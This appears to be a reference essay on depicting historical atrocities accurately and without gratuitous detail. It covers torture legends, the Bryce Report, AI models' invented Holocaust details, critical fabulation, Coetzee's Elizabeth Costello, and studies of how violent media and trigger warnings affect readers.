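His solution supports more experiential detail in the victims' own words rather than more description by the historian. It does not establish how much detail an assistant should include, but it is a reason to prefer a short, genuine quotation to a paragraph in which the model imagines what the victim felt.

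### Torture legends

A detail is not more likely to be true because it is specific. In the 1790s the German scholar Johann Philipp Siebenkees wrote that on August 14, 1515, executioners in Nuremberg had shut a forger in an iron maiden, a cabinet lined with spikes that supposedly closed on the victim. His account was as detailed as a level 3 description, listing the parts of the body that the spikes pierced and saying that the man took two days to die. No document supports it, and historians generally think he made it up, since no medieval source mentions such a device. Nineteenth-century collectors or dealers seem to have put together the famous Nuremberg cabinet, perhaps starting from a barrel-like cloak that offenders wore as a public humiliation.

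The "pear of anguish" is a metal instrument whose segments spread apart, and museums have displayed examples as torture devices for the mouth or other body openings. In a 2014 review, the historian Chris Bishop found no good evidence that torturers used them. A seventeenth-century French book describes a similar device as a gag that robbers used. Seeing a real object makes the unsupported story about its use easier to believe.

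The Viking "blood eagle" is harder to classify. Medieval Scandinavian texts report that Vikings killed a few defeated enemies, including King Ælla of Northumbria, by cutting the ribs away from the spine and pulling out the lungs. The fullest descriptions date from centuries after Ælla's death in 867. Roberta Frank argued in 1984 that later writers had misunderstood a compressed line of verse, which might mean only that Ælla's killer left the body for an eagle to tear. Other scholars disagreed. Anatomy can't show whether anyone carried out the procedure, but in 2022 Luke John Murphy and colleagues concluded from it that Vikings could have done so with the tools they had, and that the victim would have died early in the process.

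People probably repeat such stories because they are gruesome. Popular books and tourist museums have spread them for so long that a model's training text may well contain the stories, stated as fact, more often than the corrections.

### The Bryce Report

False details can discredit true ones. German troops killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France in the first months of the First World War, according to the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer. The British government appointed a committee to investigate, led by Viscount Bryce, a respected scholar and former ambassador to Washington. Its report, published in May 1915, used about 1,200 statements, mostly from Belgian refugees. The witnesses were not under oath or named in the report, and the committee members did not question them personally. Alongside well-founded accounts of mass shootings, the report included stories of soldiers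 mutilating women and children that later researchers could not confirm.

After the war, critics of propaganda used false stories like these to cast doubt on the rest. Arthur Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928) was one of their best-known books. Many readers came to believe, falsely, that the German army had done nothing unusual in Belgium.

This distrust affected how officials received reports in the next war. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, wrote that accounts of gas chambers reminded him of a 1917 story that the Germans had made fat from corpses. He called that story a lie that had led people to dismiss true reports, yet the accounts he was doubting were also true. The Bryce Report probably contributed to the disbelief, but nobody can say how much. Cavendish-Bentinck was referring to a different story, and antisemitism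 and the scale of the killing also made people slow to believe.

The committee did not need the unconfirmed stories, since the shootings alone would have justified its main finding. Deniers have exploited other errors in the same way. Soviet investigators put the dead of Auschwitz at four million. Historians now estimate about 1.1 million, and deniers cite the correction as evidence that the killing itself is a myth.

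### Details that AI models invent

Siebenkees needed a book to spread his story, but a language model can invent a new detail in any answer. UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust: Rewriting history?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT described "Holocaust by drowning" campaigns in which the Nazis supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes. No such campaigns took place, though a student might find them plausible after reading that Hungarian fascists shot Jews on the bank of the Danube. Google's Bard invented quotations from witnesses. UNESCO also warned of "the gradual erosion of public trust in authentic records", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Resurrection or distortion?*. These examples don't show how often such errors occurred, and the companies have since replaced the models involved.

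*From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) counted errors more systematically. In November 2024 the researchers put 36 questions about denialist claims to five models, in English and in one other language for each atrocity. The models gave 37 wrong answers out of 370. Of these, two were about the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine, five were about the Holocaust, and 20 were about the Cambodian genocide, 18 of them in Khmer. When the researchers repeated the test four months later, 96 percent of the answers were the same.

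One of the Khmer answers, from Meta's Llama, endorsed the claim that the Khmer Rouge killed everyone who wore glasses. The Khmer Rouge did persecute educated people, but historians reject the absolute claim.

The Cambodian count needs some caution. According to the printed answer key, the Khmer Rouge did not commit genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, but a footnote in the same paper cites a tribunal's finding that they did. Yes-or-no questions also reveal little about what a model might invent in a long narrative. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer errors of this kind, but they still have far less text to learn from about some atrocities than about others.

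People have also used AI to invent detail deliberately. In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial warned about social media pages that posted AI-generated portraits and life stories of victims who never existed.

### Filling gaps in the archives of slavery

Some scholars think carefully controlled invention could be useful. Slave traders' records may give a captive's price and death but nothing about what the person thought or said. In 2008 the scholar Saidiya Hartman introduced "critical fabulation", a way of writing that addresses such omissions by speculating within the limits of the evidence. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models could help with this across large archives. A model would offer scholars several possible reconstructions, without presenting any of them as the truth.

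They tested the idea on 156 little-known people from a collection of Black writing from the early 1700s to modern times. For each person they made a timeline of one-sentence events, hid one event and asked models to supply it. An answer counted as correct if software rated it similar enough in meaning to the hidden sentence. GPT-5-chat did best, answering 59.7 percent correctly with its most favorable prompt, and most models stayed below 50 percent. On average the models did best on people's roles, at 44.8 percent, and worst on their thoughts and opinions, at 24.9 percent.

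The biggest gap in the archives of slavery is often detail about what people experienced, and the models were worst at reconstructing a person's inner life. A sentence that resembles the hidden event can still get an important detail wrong. The researchers could check each answer against the event they had hidden, but nobody can do that when the record is actually missing.

Hartman's own essay strongly objects to filling gaps freely. She considers inventing a scene of friendship between two girls who died on a slave ship but decides against it, because she thinks the method requires restraint about completing the story. Sui and colleagues agree that speculation must not pass for fact, and they leave safeguards, such as tracking the source of each claim, to future work. But a historian can explain a published reconstruction in the notes, while a student may copy a paragraph from a chat without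 the caveat. An invented whipping could then circulate as Siebenkees's story of the forger did.

Inventing violence is even harder to justify, since formerly enslaved people such as Frederick Douglass and Harriet Jacobs left detailed testimony about it. A model could reasonably offer labeled reconstructions to a researcher or novelist who asks for them, but it should not mix them into an answer about what happened.

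### Marking what is documented, disputed or legendary

An answer can show the standing of a detail in the same sentence that gives it:

| Standing of the detail | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Documented | "A newspaper and an officer who was present both report that the executioners needed six horses." |
| Disputed | "Later Scandinavian texts say that Vikings killed Ælla this way, but scholars disagree about whether they misread an older poem." |
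| Legendary | "The story of the iron maiden dates from the 1790s, and no medieval source mentions the device." |
| Unknown | "The ship's records do not say how she died." |

A general warning at the end that some details may be inaccurate is much less useful, because the reader can't tell which ones it covers. The more graphic a detail is, the more closely the model should check its source, since people are especially likely to remember and repeat graphic details. The model should quote only words it can trace to a record. If it can't trace them, it should describe the event at level 2 and say it has no reliable source for more.

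A legend needs only enough description for the reader to recognize it. For example, an assistant can explain that the iron maiden is a myth without listing the wounds it supposedly inflicted on a forger.

An AI that questions a detail should not lead readers to doubt the whole event. When asked about Belgium in 1914, it can first say that German troops killed thousands of civilians, and then that researchers could not confirm the stories of mutilated children. If it opened with the unconfirmed stories, a reader might stop there and conclude that the killings were propaganda too.

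## When detail is gratuitous

A reader who calls a description gratuitous may mean that a detail serves no purpose, that there is more detail than the purpose requires, or that the writer seems to enjoy it. Each complaint has a different remedy, but rules about violence often fail to distinguish them. Australia's classification guidelines are a good place to start because they define the main terms separately.

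### Gratuitous, excessive and exploitative

The Australian Government defines gratuitous material in publications as "unwarranted or uncalled for" and not justified by a defensible story-line or artistic merit. It defines excessive treatment as going beyond reasonable limits, especially in detail, length or frequency. Exploitative material, under its definition, appears to "purposefully debase or abuse for the enjoyment of readers/viewers" and has no moral, artistic or other value. Its film guidelines define "exploitative" in much the same way but rely on the dictionary meaning of "gratuitous".

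The definition of "gratuitous" suits fiction better than history. A court record has no story-line and rarely has artistic merit, so most of what historians quote would be gratuitous under a literal reading. Classifiers avoid that result because the law also requires them to consider educational merit and the general character of a publication. When an assistant gives a factual answer, the user's question can replace the story-line as the test, so detail that helps answer the question is warranted.

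The definition of "exploitative" depends on how the material appears, so a classifier can judge the text without knowing what its author felt. This makes it easy to apply to AI, since nobody has to settle whether a language model can enjoy anything.

Classifiers may also refuse very detailed real violence because it is "offensive", meaning that it causes outrage or extreme disgust. An assistant shouldn't refuse detail for this reason. An accurate account of a massacre ought to cause some outrage, and "offensive" describes the reader's reaction rather than a fault in the writing.

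These definitions may change. The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2026), a review by outside researchers, calls the guidelines' language ambiguous and open to bias. It proposes clearer terms that balance community concern with evidence of actual harm. Such evidence could improve the rules on impact, but deciding whether a passage describes suffering with relish would still require a judgment about the writing.

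### Purpose, proportion and attitude

The execution of William Wallace in London in 1305 shows how the three tests differ. Edward I's officials hanged, disembowelled and beheaded the Scottish leader, then cut his body into quarters and sent them to Newcastle, Berwick, Stirling and Perth.

The purpose test is to ask what the reader would lose without a particular detail. Without the four towns, for example, the reader would lose the evidence of whom the king wanted to frighten. The answer has to be specific to the detail, because "it shows how terrible the execution was" could justify including any detail.

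How much detail is proportionate depends on the claim. For someone asking how England punished treason, one clause on the disembowelling is enough to show what the punishment involved, and a paragraph adds little. An investigator who wants to prove that police used the same method in twenty stations may need twenty similar accounts, because the repetition is the evidence.

A writer's attitude can make an account gratuitous without any extra detail. Calling Wallace's death "a gloriously grisly send-off" describes no further injuries, but it invites the reader to enjoy the ones already described. Arrangement matters too. The Australian Government counts placement, length and frequency among the ways a publication can emphasize something, so a neutral sentence about a wound may still be exploitative as a headline.

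A writer can cut a detail that has no purpose and shorten one that runs too long. A tone that relishes the cruelty needs rewriting, because a better reason for the detail or a shorter version won't fix it. The companies' rules cover purpose, proportion and attitude without separating them. Google's "gratuitous" concerns purpose and its "excessive" concerns proportion, while Anthropic's "glorify" concerns attitude.

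### Three difficult requests

Suppose a horror fan asks an assistant for the most gruesome punishments of the Middle Ages. The attitude test applies to the answer, so the fan's expectation of enjoying it doesn't make it exploitative, and many people first become interested in history through its horrors. The model can describe Wallace's execution in documented detail and explain what the king gained from it, without sensationalizing it. The greater danger is probably inaccuracy, because a request for the most gruesome punishments can easily lead the model to include myths such as the iron maiden. If the fan keeps demanding something worse, the model will run out of documented punishments. It can then say so and offer to write a horror story instead.

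In a true-crime script about a real murder, the way a detail is presented can make it gratuitous. Detectives may have worked out from the position of a wound that the killer was left-handed, in which case the detail helps explain the investigation. If the script stops on the wound just before an advertisement, it is using the same detail to keep people watching. An assistant could keep the detail, move it to the part about the investigation and end the segment on something else. It could also suggest giving more time to the victim's life. *The Five* (2019), by the historian Hallie Rubenhold, does this for the women usually counted as Jack the Ripper's victims. It leaves the murders out almost entirely, but doesn't feel evasive because the women are its subject.

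In the third case, a woman finds a record from Mauthausen, a Nazi concentration camp in Austria, that gives her great-grandfather's cause of death as heart failure. She asks how he died. Her purpose is serious, but the available detail may not be about him. SS clerks often recorded false natural causes, so repeating the entry without comment could mislead her. A long description of men dying in the camp's quarry would also mislead her by implying that he was one of them. A good answer would explain that the entry is unreliable, name the main ways prisoners died there, and say that this record can't show which applied to him. She may want much more detail than a stranger would, or none, and the model can let her choose.

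### The dignity of victims

All three tests concern the account and its readers, but some critics object on behalf of the people it describes. Damiens did not consent to a crowd watching him die, and a detailed description lets more people learn or take pleasure from his humiliation, again without his consent. On this view, even useful, brief and sober detail may wrong the victim.

It is not obvious whom gratuitous detail wrongs. The dead can't feel embarrassed, so the argument must assume either that people keep some claims after death, as most of us believe about wills and corpses, or that the detail harms someone living. Relatives are the clearest case. Descriptions can also affect a whole group if readers mostly read about its members as bodies being injured.

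Saidiya Hartman's *Scenes of Subjection* (1997) begins with this last concern. In his 1845 *Narrative*, Frederick Douglass described how, as a small child, he saw his master whip his aunt Hester. He called the scene "the blood-stained gate, the entrance to the hell of slavery". Hartman declines to reproduce his description because she thinks that writers repeat such scenes too easily and that routinely displaying injured Black bodies can numb readers to the suffering or entertain them.

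Hartman also distrusts sympathy. The abolitionist John Rankin tried to make slavery real to his brother by imagining himself, his wife and his children under the whip. Hartman argues that this substitution erases the enslaved person, because the reader ends up feeling for Rankin's family. She writes instead about less spectacular forms of domination, such as traders making captives dance before a sale.

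Fred Moten argues in *In the Break* (2003) that Hartman doesn't avoid the scene by declining to reproduce it, since she names it and explains her refusal, and the violence returns in the other scenes she analyzes. Moten discusses the passage directly and focuses on Hester's screams, which he interprets as a form of resistance and connects with later Black music.

Moten seems right that a reference brings the scene back for anyone who has read Douglass, but it brings back less than a full quotation would, and Hartman may reasonably prefer that. Her choice also relies on readers being able to look up the scene in the first chapter of the *Narrative*. A student who asks an assistant what happened to Aunt Hester is trying to find out what that chapter contains, so refusing on Hartman's grounds would misapply her argument. The assistant can say who whipped Hester, why, and what the child saw,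 and leave the fuller description to Douglass's book. Douglass chose to publish that description, but Hester left no account, so we can't know whether she would have agreed.

### The pornography of pain

Good intentions don't settle the question of attitude, as the historian Karen Halttunen explains in a 1995 article on humanitarianism and what she calls the "pornography of pain". She argues that eighteenth-century ideas about sensibility taught respectable people to find the pain of others intolerable, and that making pain forbidden also made it exciting. Reformers who opposed slavery and flogging filled their writing with graphic scenes to arouse sympathy. They knew these scenes might also excite readers, and often apologized to them before going on.

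Her evidence is historical, so it can't show how a particular reader today will respond. But it suggests that readers can tell little about a passage from the apology or warning before it. An assistant that writes "this is deeply distressing" and then lingers over every wound has not passed the attitude test.

### When leaving detail out is the insult

The dignity argument can also favor detail. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, began work in December 1995 and at first let victims tell their stories in their own way. *The Gorgon's Head* (Zinato, 2019) describes how the commission later adopted a database that divided events into 48 types of act and sorted people into victims, perpetrators and witnesses. By the end of 1997, staff were using a short questionnaire. Many victims refused to sign the resulting statements because they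 felt the process had stripped their stories of context, order and vital details.

These victims were defending their own testimony, so their refusal doesn't give strangers permission to describe them at will. They also minded losing the sequence and meaning of events at least as much as losing the description of their injuries. Even so, an assistant that summarizes a survivor's statement as "the witness suffered mistreatment" repeats the commission's mistake. Respect for victims is a better reason to emphasize what they emphasized than to remove every graphic detail.

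### Looking and refusing to look

Historians and critics have argued over similar questions about photographs. In her 2008 article "Choosing Not to Look", the historian Susan Crane asked whether Holocaust atrocity photographs had reached the limit of their usefulness. Perpetrators took many of them, the people in them did not consent, and constant reproduction had turned some into familiar symbols. She suggested withdrawing many from general view, without destroying them, so that people would again have to decide to look.

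Crane later worked with White and Weinhold on *Dehumanization and Incitement*, a teaching handout with a more practical approach. It discusses the famous photograph of a boy with raised hands in the Warsaw Ghetto. An SS officer probably took it in 1943, after weeks of Jewish armed resistance, for a report celebrating the ghetto's destruction. American students who see it without that history often ask why the Jews didn't fight back. The handout has students find out who took the photograph and why, and then imagine looking out from it at what the boy could see.

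Susie Linfield defends looking at photographs of atrocity in *The Cruel Radiance* (2010). She denies that a viewer must share the photographer's contempt, and argues that critics who want victims to appear dignified are asking photographs to conceal what persecution did to them. Georges Didi-Huberman has an unusually strong case for looking. *Images in Spite of All*, published in French in 2003, discusses four photographs that prisoners secretly took at Birkenau in August 1944 while the SS forced them to work at the crematoria. The prisoners risked their lives so that people outside would see. He thinks people fail those prisoners when they refuse to look on the ground that no image could represent the Holocaust.

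Didi-Huberman also criticized later editors for cropping the photographs. The editors enlarged the bodies and figures to show the victims more clearly, but they cut out the dark doorway where the photographer had been hiding, and with it the evidence of the danger.

Susan Sontag wrote in *On Photography* (1977) that repeated exposure to images of suffering deadens the conscience, but she questioned that claim in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003). There she suggested that perhaps only people who could relieve extreme suffering, or learn from it, have a right to look at images of it, and that the rest of us are voyeurs. The exception for learning covers nearly everyone who asks an assistant a question, including many horror fans.

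A perpetrator's photograph keeps the perpetrator's viewpoint, but someone writing about the same event can choose another. Writers can easily miss this choice when their best source is the killers' own official report, because a faithful summary may repeat the killers' view of the victims as a passive mass. Crane's concern about viewpoint therefore applies to text more directly than her proposal to withdraw the pictures does. An assistant can often address that concern by adding facts, such as the weeks of fighting in Warsaw, without making the answer more or less graphic.

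### Elizabeth Costello's objection

In fiction, the writer also decides what the perpetrators say. German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb on July 20, 1944. The regime hanged many of the plotters at Plötzensee prison in Berlin, and Paul West imagined the hangings in his novel *The Very Rich Hours of Count von Stauffenberg* (1980). The title character of J. M. Coetzee's *Elizabeth Costello* (2003), an aging Australian novelist, reads West's book. In the Spanish text that Letras Libres (2003) published, her reading goes reasonably well until she reaches the executions. The hangman taunts the old men about what their bodies will do on the rope, and Costello decides the passage is obscene. She says so in a lecture in Amsterdam, with West in the room.

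Her case, put together from the lecture and her private thoughts, runs roughly as follows:

1. Writing that can make people better can also make them worse.
2. A novelist who writes such a scene has to imagine it fully, including the hangman's pleasure, and may come away harmed.
3. Readers who enter the scene run the same risk.
4. The killers humiliated these men behind closed doors, and publishing the humiliation prolongs it.
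5. Nothing the scene achieves is worth these costs.

Costello privately concludes that such things should stay hidden, but in the lecture she asks only that writers "be wary" of them (quoted in Ryan, 2005, *A Woman Thinking in Dark Times?*). The first premise could justify wariness, but it doesn't identify which scenes do harm, and Costello's main evidence is her own distress.

Coetzee gives Costello a past that helps explain that distress. When she was nineteen, she refused a man who had picked her up, and he beat her and broke her jaw, with evident enjoyment. She has never told anyone about it. Ryan connects this memory with her reaction to the hangman. The memory doesn't refute her argument, and some readers certainly have similar memories, but it makes her response a poor guide to everyone else's. A man in her audience objects that others might learn from West's pages, an argument that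 the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa later took up in his reply to Coetzee.

The fourth premise also counts against Costello. In a few lines she describes the prisoners' cast-off clothes, their whimpering and the hangman's jokes, and Ryan thinks she describes the scene better than West does. Her protest has the same difficulty that Moten found in Hartman's refusal to retell the beating, but it is worse for Costello because she does describe the scene.

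The fifth premise is too sweeping. The mockery has a purpose in the novel, since it shows that the regime wanted to degrade these men as well as kill them. But a reader could learn that from one taunt, so Costello may have a fair complaint about proportion. She may have a better one about attitude, because if the hangman is the liveliest speaker in the scene, the reader is in effect sharing his fun, whatever West intended. That is a good reason for a novelist to take care over who gets the best lines, but it doesn't justify leaving the hangings out.

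Her argument also may not be Coetzee's own. VQR's review essay *Elizabeth Costello* treats her arguments as what a character says in a particular situation, and reports that Coetzee first read the chapter at a conference on evil in the Netherlands in June 2002. London Review of Books' *In a Cold Country* similarly describes him as staging an argument without trying to win it.

### Coetzee's essay on torture

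Coetzee had written about the subject in his own voice in "Into the Dark Chamber", an essay of January 1986, when South African police were torturing opponents of apartheid. McGregor, in *The Person of the Torturer*, finds two dilemmas in the essay. The first is that a novelist either condones torture by ignoring it or helps the state spread fear by depicting it. The second is that the novelist may turn the torturer into a cliché or a figure of false grandeur.

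The essay supports silence less than Costello does. Coetzee thought the writer's task was to imagine torture and death on terms other than the state's. His novel *Waiting for the Barbarians* (1980) is set in an unnamed empire that readers could recognize as South Africa. Zinato points out that an officer in the novel attributes a prisoner's death to head injuries, as the police did when the activist Steve Biko died in custody.

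The risk that a torture scene will spread fear also depends on when it is written. In 1986 a vivid scene could frighten South Africans who might be arrested the next day. A scene about the Plötzensee hangings no longer helps the Nazi state intimidate anyone, so this part of the essay is a weak argument against describing atrocities by fallen regimes.

The problem of how to portray the torturer does not become outdated in the same way. The critic Susan Van Zanten Gallagher thinks Coetzee solved it by making his decent magistrate recognize himself in the secret policeman. McGregor disagrees because he finds Coetzee's torturers to be faceless functionaries, one of the clichés the essay lists. But he thinks writers can avoid both cliché and glamour, and argues this by comparing the novel with Jacques Pauw's journalism about a real commander of an apartheid death squad. If he is right, paying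 close attention to an actual perpetrator may be one way to do so.

### A massacre scene for a novel

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for a scene from the sack of Magdeburg in 1631, when an imperial army stormed the city and about 20,000 people died. In the scene, soldiers break into a baker's house while his daughter hides in the flour store. Both characters are invented.

A factual answer about Magdeburg should give the death toll and the causes, but it doesn't need to describe the smell of the streets. The scene can leave out most of those facts and describe what the girl senses. She doesn't know how many people are dying, but she can smell smoke, recognize a neighbor's voice and misunderstand what she hears. Sensory elaboration, the top level of this reference's scale, is ordinary in fiction. The story may also show a soldier's thoughts, even if he is bored or pleased. His pleasure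 doesn't make the scene exploitative as long as the baker remains a person with something to say and not just a body for the soldier to use.

The scene doesn't need to show much injury. The girl could hear the soldiers ask her father for money over and over, then stop asking. But the novelist decides how much to show. If the novelist wants the killing on the page, an assistant that writes "chaos engulfed the house" softens the scene and misrepresents the massacre by not showing anyone getting hurt.

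The three tests still apply, and the purpose comes from the story. A wound may matter because the girl will have to dress it in the next chapter. If the user keeps asking for longer descriptions of injuries while the plot and characters disappear, the detail no longer serves the story, and the AI could ask the user what the scene should accomplish next.

Even in fiction, usable instructions for killing and sexualized descriptions of children are not justified. Rape was part of many massacres, and a novel can make clear that it happened without describing the act. The Australian Government has a similar standard even for magazines restricted to adults, which may depict realistic violence in detail but should not describe sexual violence in detail.

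### When the victims are named and real

The men executed in West's scene were real, a problem that Costello doesn't separate from the scene's other problems. According to an account attributed to a prison warder, the hangman joked as he worked, but West invented the jokes in the novel. Invented details can spread to other writing. Ryan places the executions in Coetzee's story in an underground cellar, but the actual room, now part of a memorial, is in a brick shed at ground level. That error does no harm, but a fabricated last word or moment of cowardice could damage a real person's reputation.

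The dead cannot consent, and it isn't clear who can consent for them. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) considers AI duplicates that would answer questions as if they were a Holocaust survivor. It asks whether relatives should be able to give permission, and what happens if they use the duplicate for a cause the dead person opposed. The framework it applies also requires some positive value, openness about what the duplicate is, steps to reduce harm, and a check on whether the occasion calls for a real person.

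A character in a novel is much less than a duplicate of a real person, since readers know that a novelist wrote the lines, and they can't question the character. Requiring consent from every historical figure would rule out the historical novel. Asking an assistant to speak as a named victim and narrate her own death is closer to the cases Kozlovski and Makhortykh have in mind. People may mistake the words for testimony, especially if someone copies them without the prompt. A third-person scene, or an invented victim beside the real ones, would usually serve the story just as well.

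The model has more reason to keep close to the record, and to leave out humiliations that nobody documented, when the victims are recent, because their children might read the scene. A woman murdered in Rwanda in 1994 may well have living children, unlike a named burgher killed at Magdeburg in 1631.

If a novelist asked an assistant for a scene of the Plötzensee hangings, the assistant could describe the room, the waiting and a hangman who jokes. It should then tell the novelist that it made up the specific jokes, so the novelist can decide whether to keep them and whether to mention the invention in an author's note.

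## What vivid accounts do to readers

Elizabeth Costello feared that a torture scene could damage its readers, while antislavery writers hoped such scenes would make readers act. Psychologists can test both predictions, but they have mostly studied news coverage, photographs and film. The few experiments with written text suggest that reading about violence briefly upsets many people and seldom does lasting harm.

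### News coverage of the Boston Marathon bombing

Two bombs at the finish line of the 2013 Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Two to four weeks later, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults online for *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014). Respondents estimated how many hours a day they had followed coverage in the week after the attack, and rated 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge.

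People who reported six or more hours of coverage a day scored about 16 points higher for acute stress, on a scale from 30 to 180, than people who reported less than an hour and a half. People who had been at or near the bombing, or had someone close to them there, scored only about six points higher than everyone else. Those who followed the most coverage also had more than nine times the odds of "high" acute stress, though that estimate is imprecise, and only 4.5 percent of the sample reached that level.

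The researchers added up hours of television, radio, print, online news and social media, so an hour spent scrolling through a phone with the television on counted as two. Some totals came to 33 hours a day. Because the hours were combined, we also can't tell whether newspaper readers fared better than television viewers.

Hours of coverage are a poor measure of graphic detail. *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) describes a later analysis of the Boston data that used a better one, how often people had seen bloody images. People with more exposure to these images had more symptoms and coped less well six months after the bombing, even after adjustment for total hours of coverage. This is reasonable evidence about pictures, but the review lists the effects of written depictions among the questions researchers still need to answer.

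An adult who asks an assistant about a massacre may spend two minutes reading about something that happened long ago. The Boston respondents were following an attack in their own country, and a suspect was still at large for part of that week. NSF, the US agency that funded the survey, cautions that the findings do not imply that reading one article will necessarily increase stress.

### Whether distressed people seek out more coverage

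A survey taken at one time can't show whether coverage distressed people or distressed people looked for more coverage. Holman and her colleagues adjusted for respondents' earlier diagnoses of anxiety and depression and for their usual television habits, and the association hardly changed. But a past diagnosis doesn't measure how frightened someone was that week. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that distress and exposure to coverage each increased the other.

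Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, surveyed 4,165 people four times over the three years after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. The last survey began five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. People who had spent more time on coverage of the bombing had more post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those with more symptoms worried more about future violence two years after the bombing (0.44), and those who worried more then spent somewhat more time on coverage of the Orlando shooting (0.23).

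The order of events makes it more believable that coverage contributes to distress. It also supports the opposite explanation, that distress leads people to watch more coverage, since worry came before the extra viewing in the Orlando case. Thompson and her colleagues advise news organizations to prefer informational accounts to "lengthy descriptions of carnage". The advice is sensible, but their surveys measured hours of coverage and did not compare kinds of description.

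Other surveys have similar limits. In *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms*, Robert, Stene and colleagues (2021) extended the American findings to 1,760 people in France after the Paris attacks of November 2015, but they asked about television, internet images and social media rather than newspapers. By contrast, participants in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* reported less distress about the marathon bombing after periods with more coverage of it. That result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests, and the journal later published a correction to the paper.

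In laboratory experiments, distressing film footage has caused brief flashbacks in some volunteers. Readers, though, have to imagine the images and sounds that a film supplies, and they can stop or skim more easily.

### Distress from reading

Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021) provide unusually direct evidence of how text affects readers in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*. They recruited 355 students at four American universities and assigned 319 of them to read roughly 17 pages of Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that describe physical and sexual assault. The other 36 read a passage from the same book without any assault. Students rated their distress from 0 to 10 straight after reading, about two days later and two weeks later.

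Readers of the assault passages initially reported average distress between 5 and 6, depending on whether they had experienced trauma. Their average fell below 3 within about two days and to around 2 after two weeks. By the second rating, the difference from the control group was no longer statistically significant. However, the control group had so few students that the study could have missed a small lasting difference.

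The researchers took no rating before the students began, so some of the initial distress may have come from anticipation. They also excluded students whose answers changed very sharply between surveys, because many seemed to have clicked through without reading the questions. This is a common precaution, but it could also have removed students whom the passage had badly affected.

Morrison's passages are fiction, and a true account might be harder to read. In one experiment that Holman and her colleagues review, people reacted less negatively to gory photographs when researchers told them the pictures came from films, though this was more true of men than of women. Readers of an assistant's answer about a real massacre can't distance themselves that way. But the students read far more than a typical answer contains, and few factual summaries are as skillfully written as Morrison's passages.

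These results give little reason to withhold a plain statement or documented particulars from an adult who has asked. They give weaker support to sensory elaboration, because Kimble and his colleagues did not compare a vivid version of the passage with a restrained one. If both versions inform the reader equally well, even an hour of needless distress is a reason to prefer the restrained one.

### Content warnings

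Many writers put a warning before a disturbing passage so that readers can prepare themselves or turn away. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies of whether this works. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, a summary by the organization that publishes the journal, gives the number of studies behind each result:

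- In nine studies, warnings made no difference to how distressed people felt after seeing the material.
- In five studies, people who received a warning felt more anxious before the material began.
- In five studies, people who received a warning were about as likely to view the material as people who did not.
- In three studies, warnings had no effect on how well people understood a text.

The third result is less settled than the others. According to the abstract of the journal version, findings on avoidance were mixed, and warnings increased engagement with negative material in some circumstances. The studies were also narrow in scope. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a commentary by suicide prevention researchers, notes that they involved adults, mostly in Western countries, and usually measured reactions in a single session.

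A later study of young people's social media use is consistent with the meta-analysis's findings on avoidance. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes how 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90 percent of those who saw a warning looked at the content anyway, mainly out of curiosity, and people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were no more likely to avoid it. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show that the warnings attracted anyone.

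People seem to overestimate how often warnings lead readers to avoid material. In a survey reported in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48 percent of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71 percent thought it would lead others to. When Kimble and his colleagues offered students a milder passage, only 14 of 319 chose it, most commonly because it seemed more interesting.

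### An assistant that opens with a warning

An assistant shouldn't expect a warning like "this answer contains disturbing content" to make the rest of the answer less upsetting, so the warning doesn't justify including more graphic detail. Someone who asks how prisoners died in a camp already knows the answer will be grim, and the warning gives them little chance to decide whether to read on, because the description appears directly below it.

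The meta-analysis covered only warnings that the material might stir up emotions or memories connected with a person's past. It left out general notices such as age ratings, so it offers little evidence about short factual labels. A label could help when the user didn't ask about violence. For example, if someone planning a holiday asks about the history of a village where a massacre took place, the assistant can mention the massacre in one sentence and ask whether the user wants to know more.

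Such an offer differs from the warnings in most of these trials because the graphic text doesn't exist until the user asks for it. That may make it more effective, though curiosity could lead nearly everyone to accept. Even then, the user would have chosen the detail, and that choice has some value whether or not it reduces distress.

Some warnings have a purpose that distress scales don't measure. In Australia, broadcasters warn Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander audiences before showing images or giving names of people who have died, because seeing or hearing them can break strongly held cultural prohibitions. The warning helps people who want to observe these prohibitions, even if it doesn't reduce their anxiety.

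### Gore as a distraction from learning

Educational psychologists use the term "seductive details" for material that is interesting but irrelevant to what a lesson is meant to teach. In a 1998 experiment, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had college students read an explanation of how lightning forms. Some versions also included facts about people struck by lightning, and students who read those versions remembered less of the explanation.

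Many later studies found the same pattern. Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) combined 58 of them, with more than 7,500 students, according to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning*. The Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details* describes the harm to learning as small to moderate. Sundararajan called the effect "fairly small" in an email to a teacher, quoted in Learning and the Brain's *Seductive details*.

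A newer meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026), found a smaller effect across 50 studies, with a standardized difference of −0.16. An effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The harm was greatest for comprehension, then recall, then applying the material to new problems.

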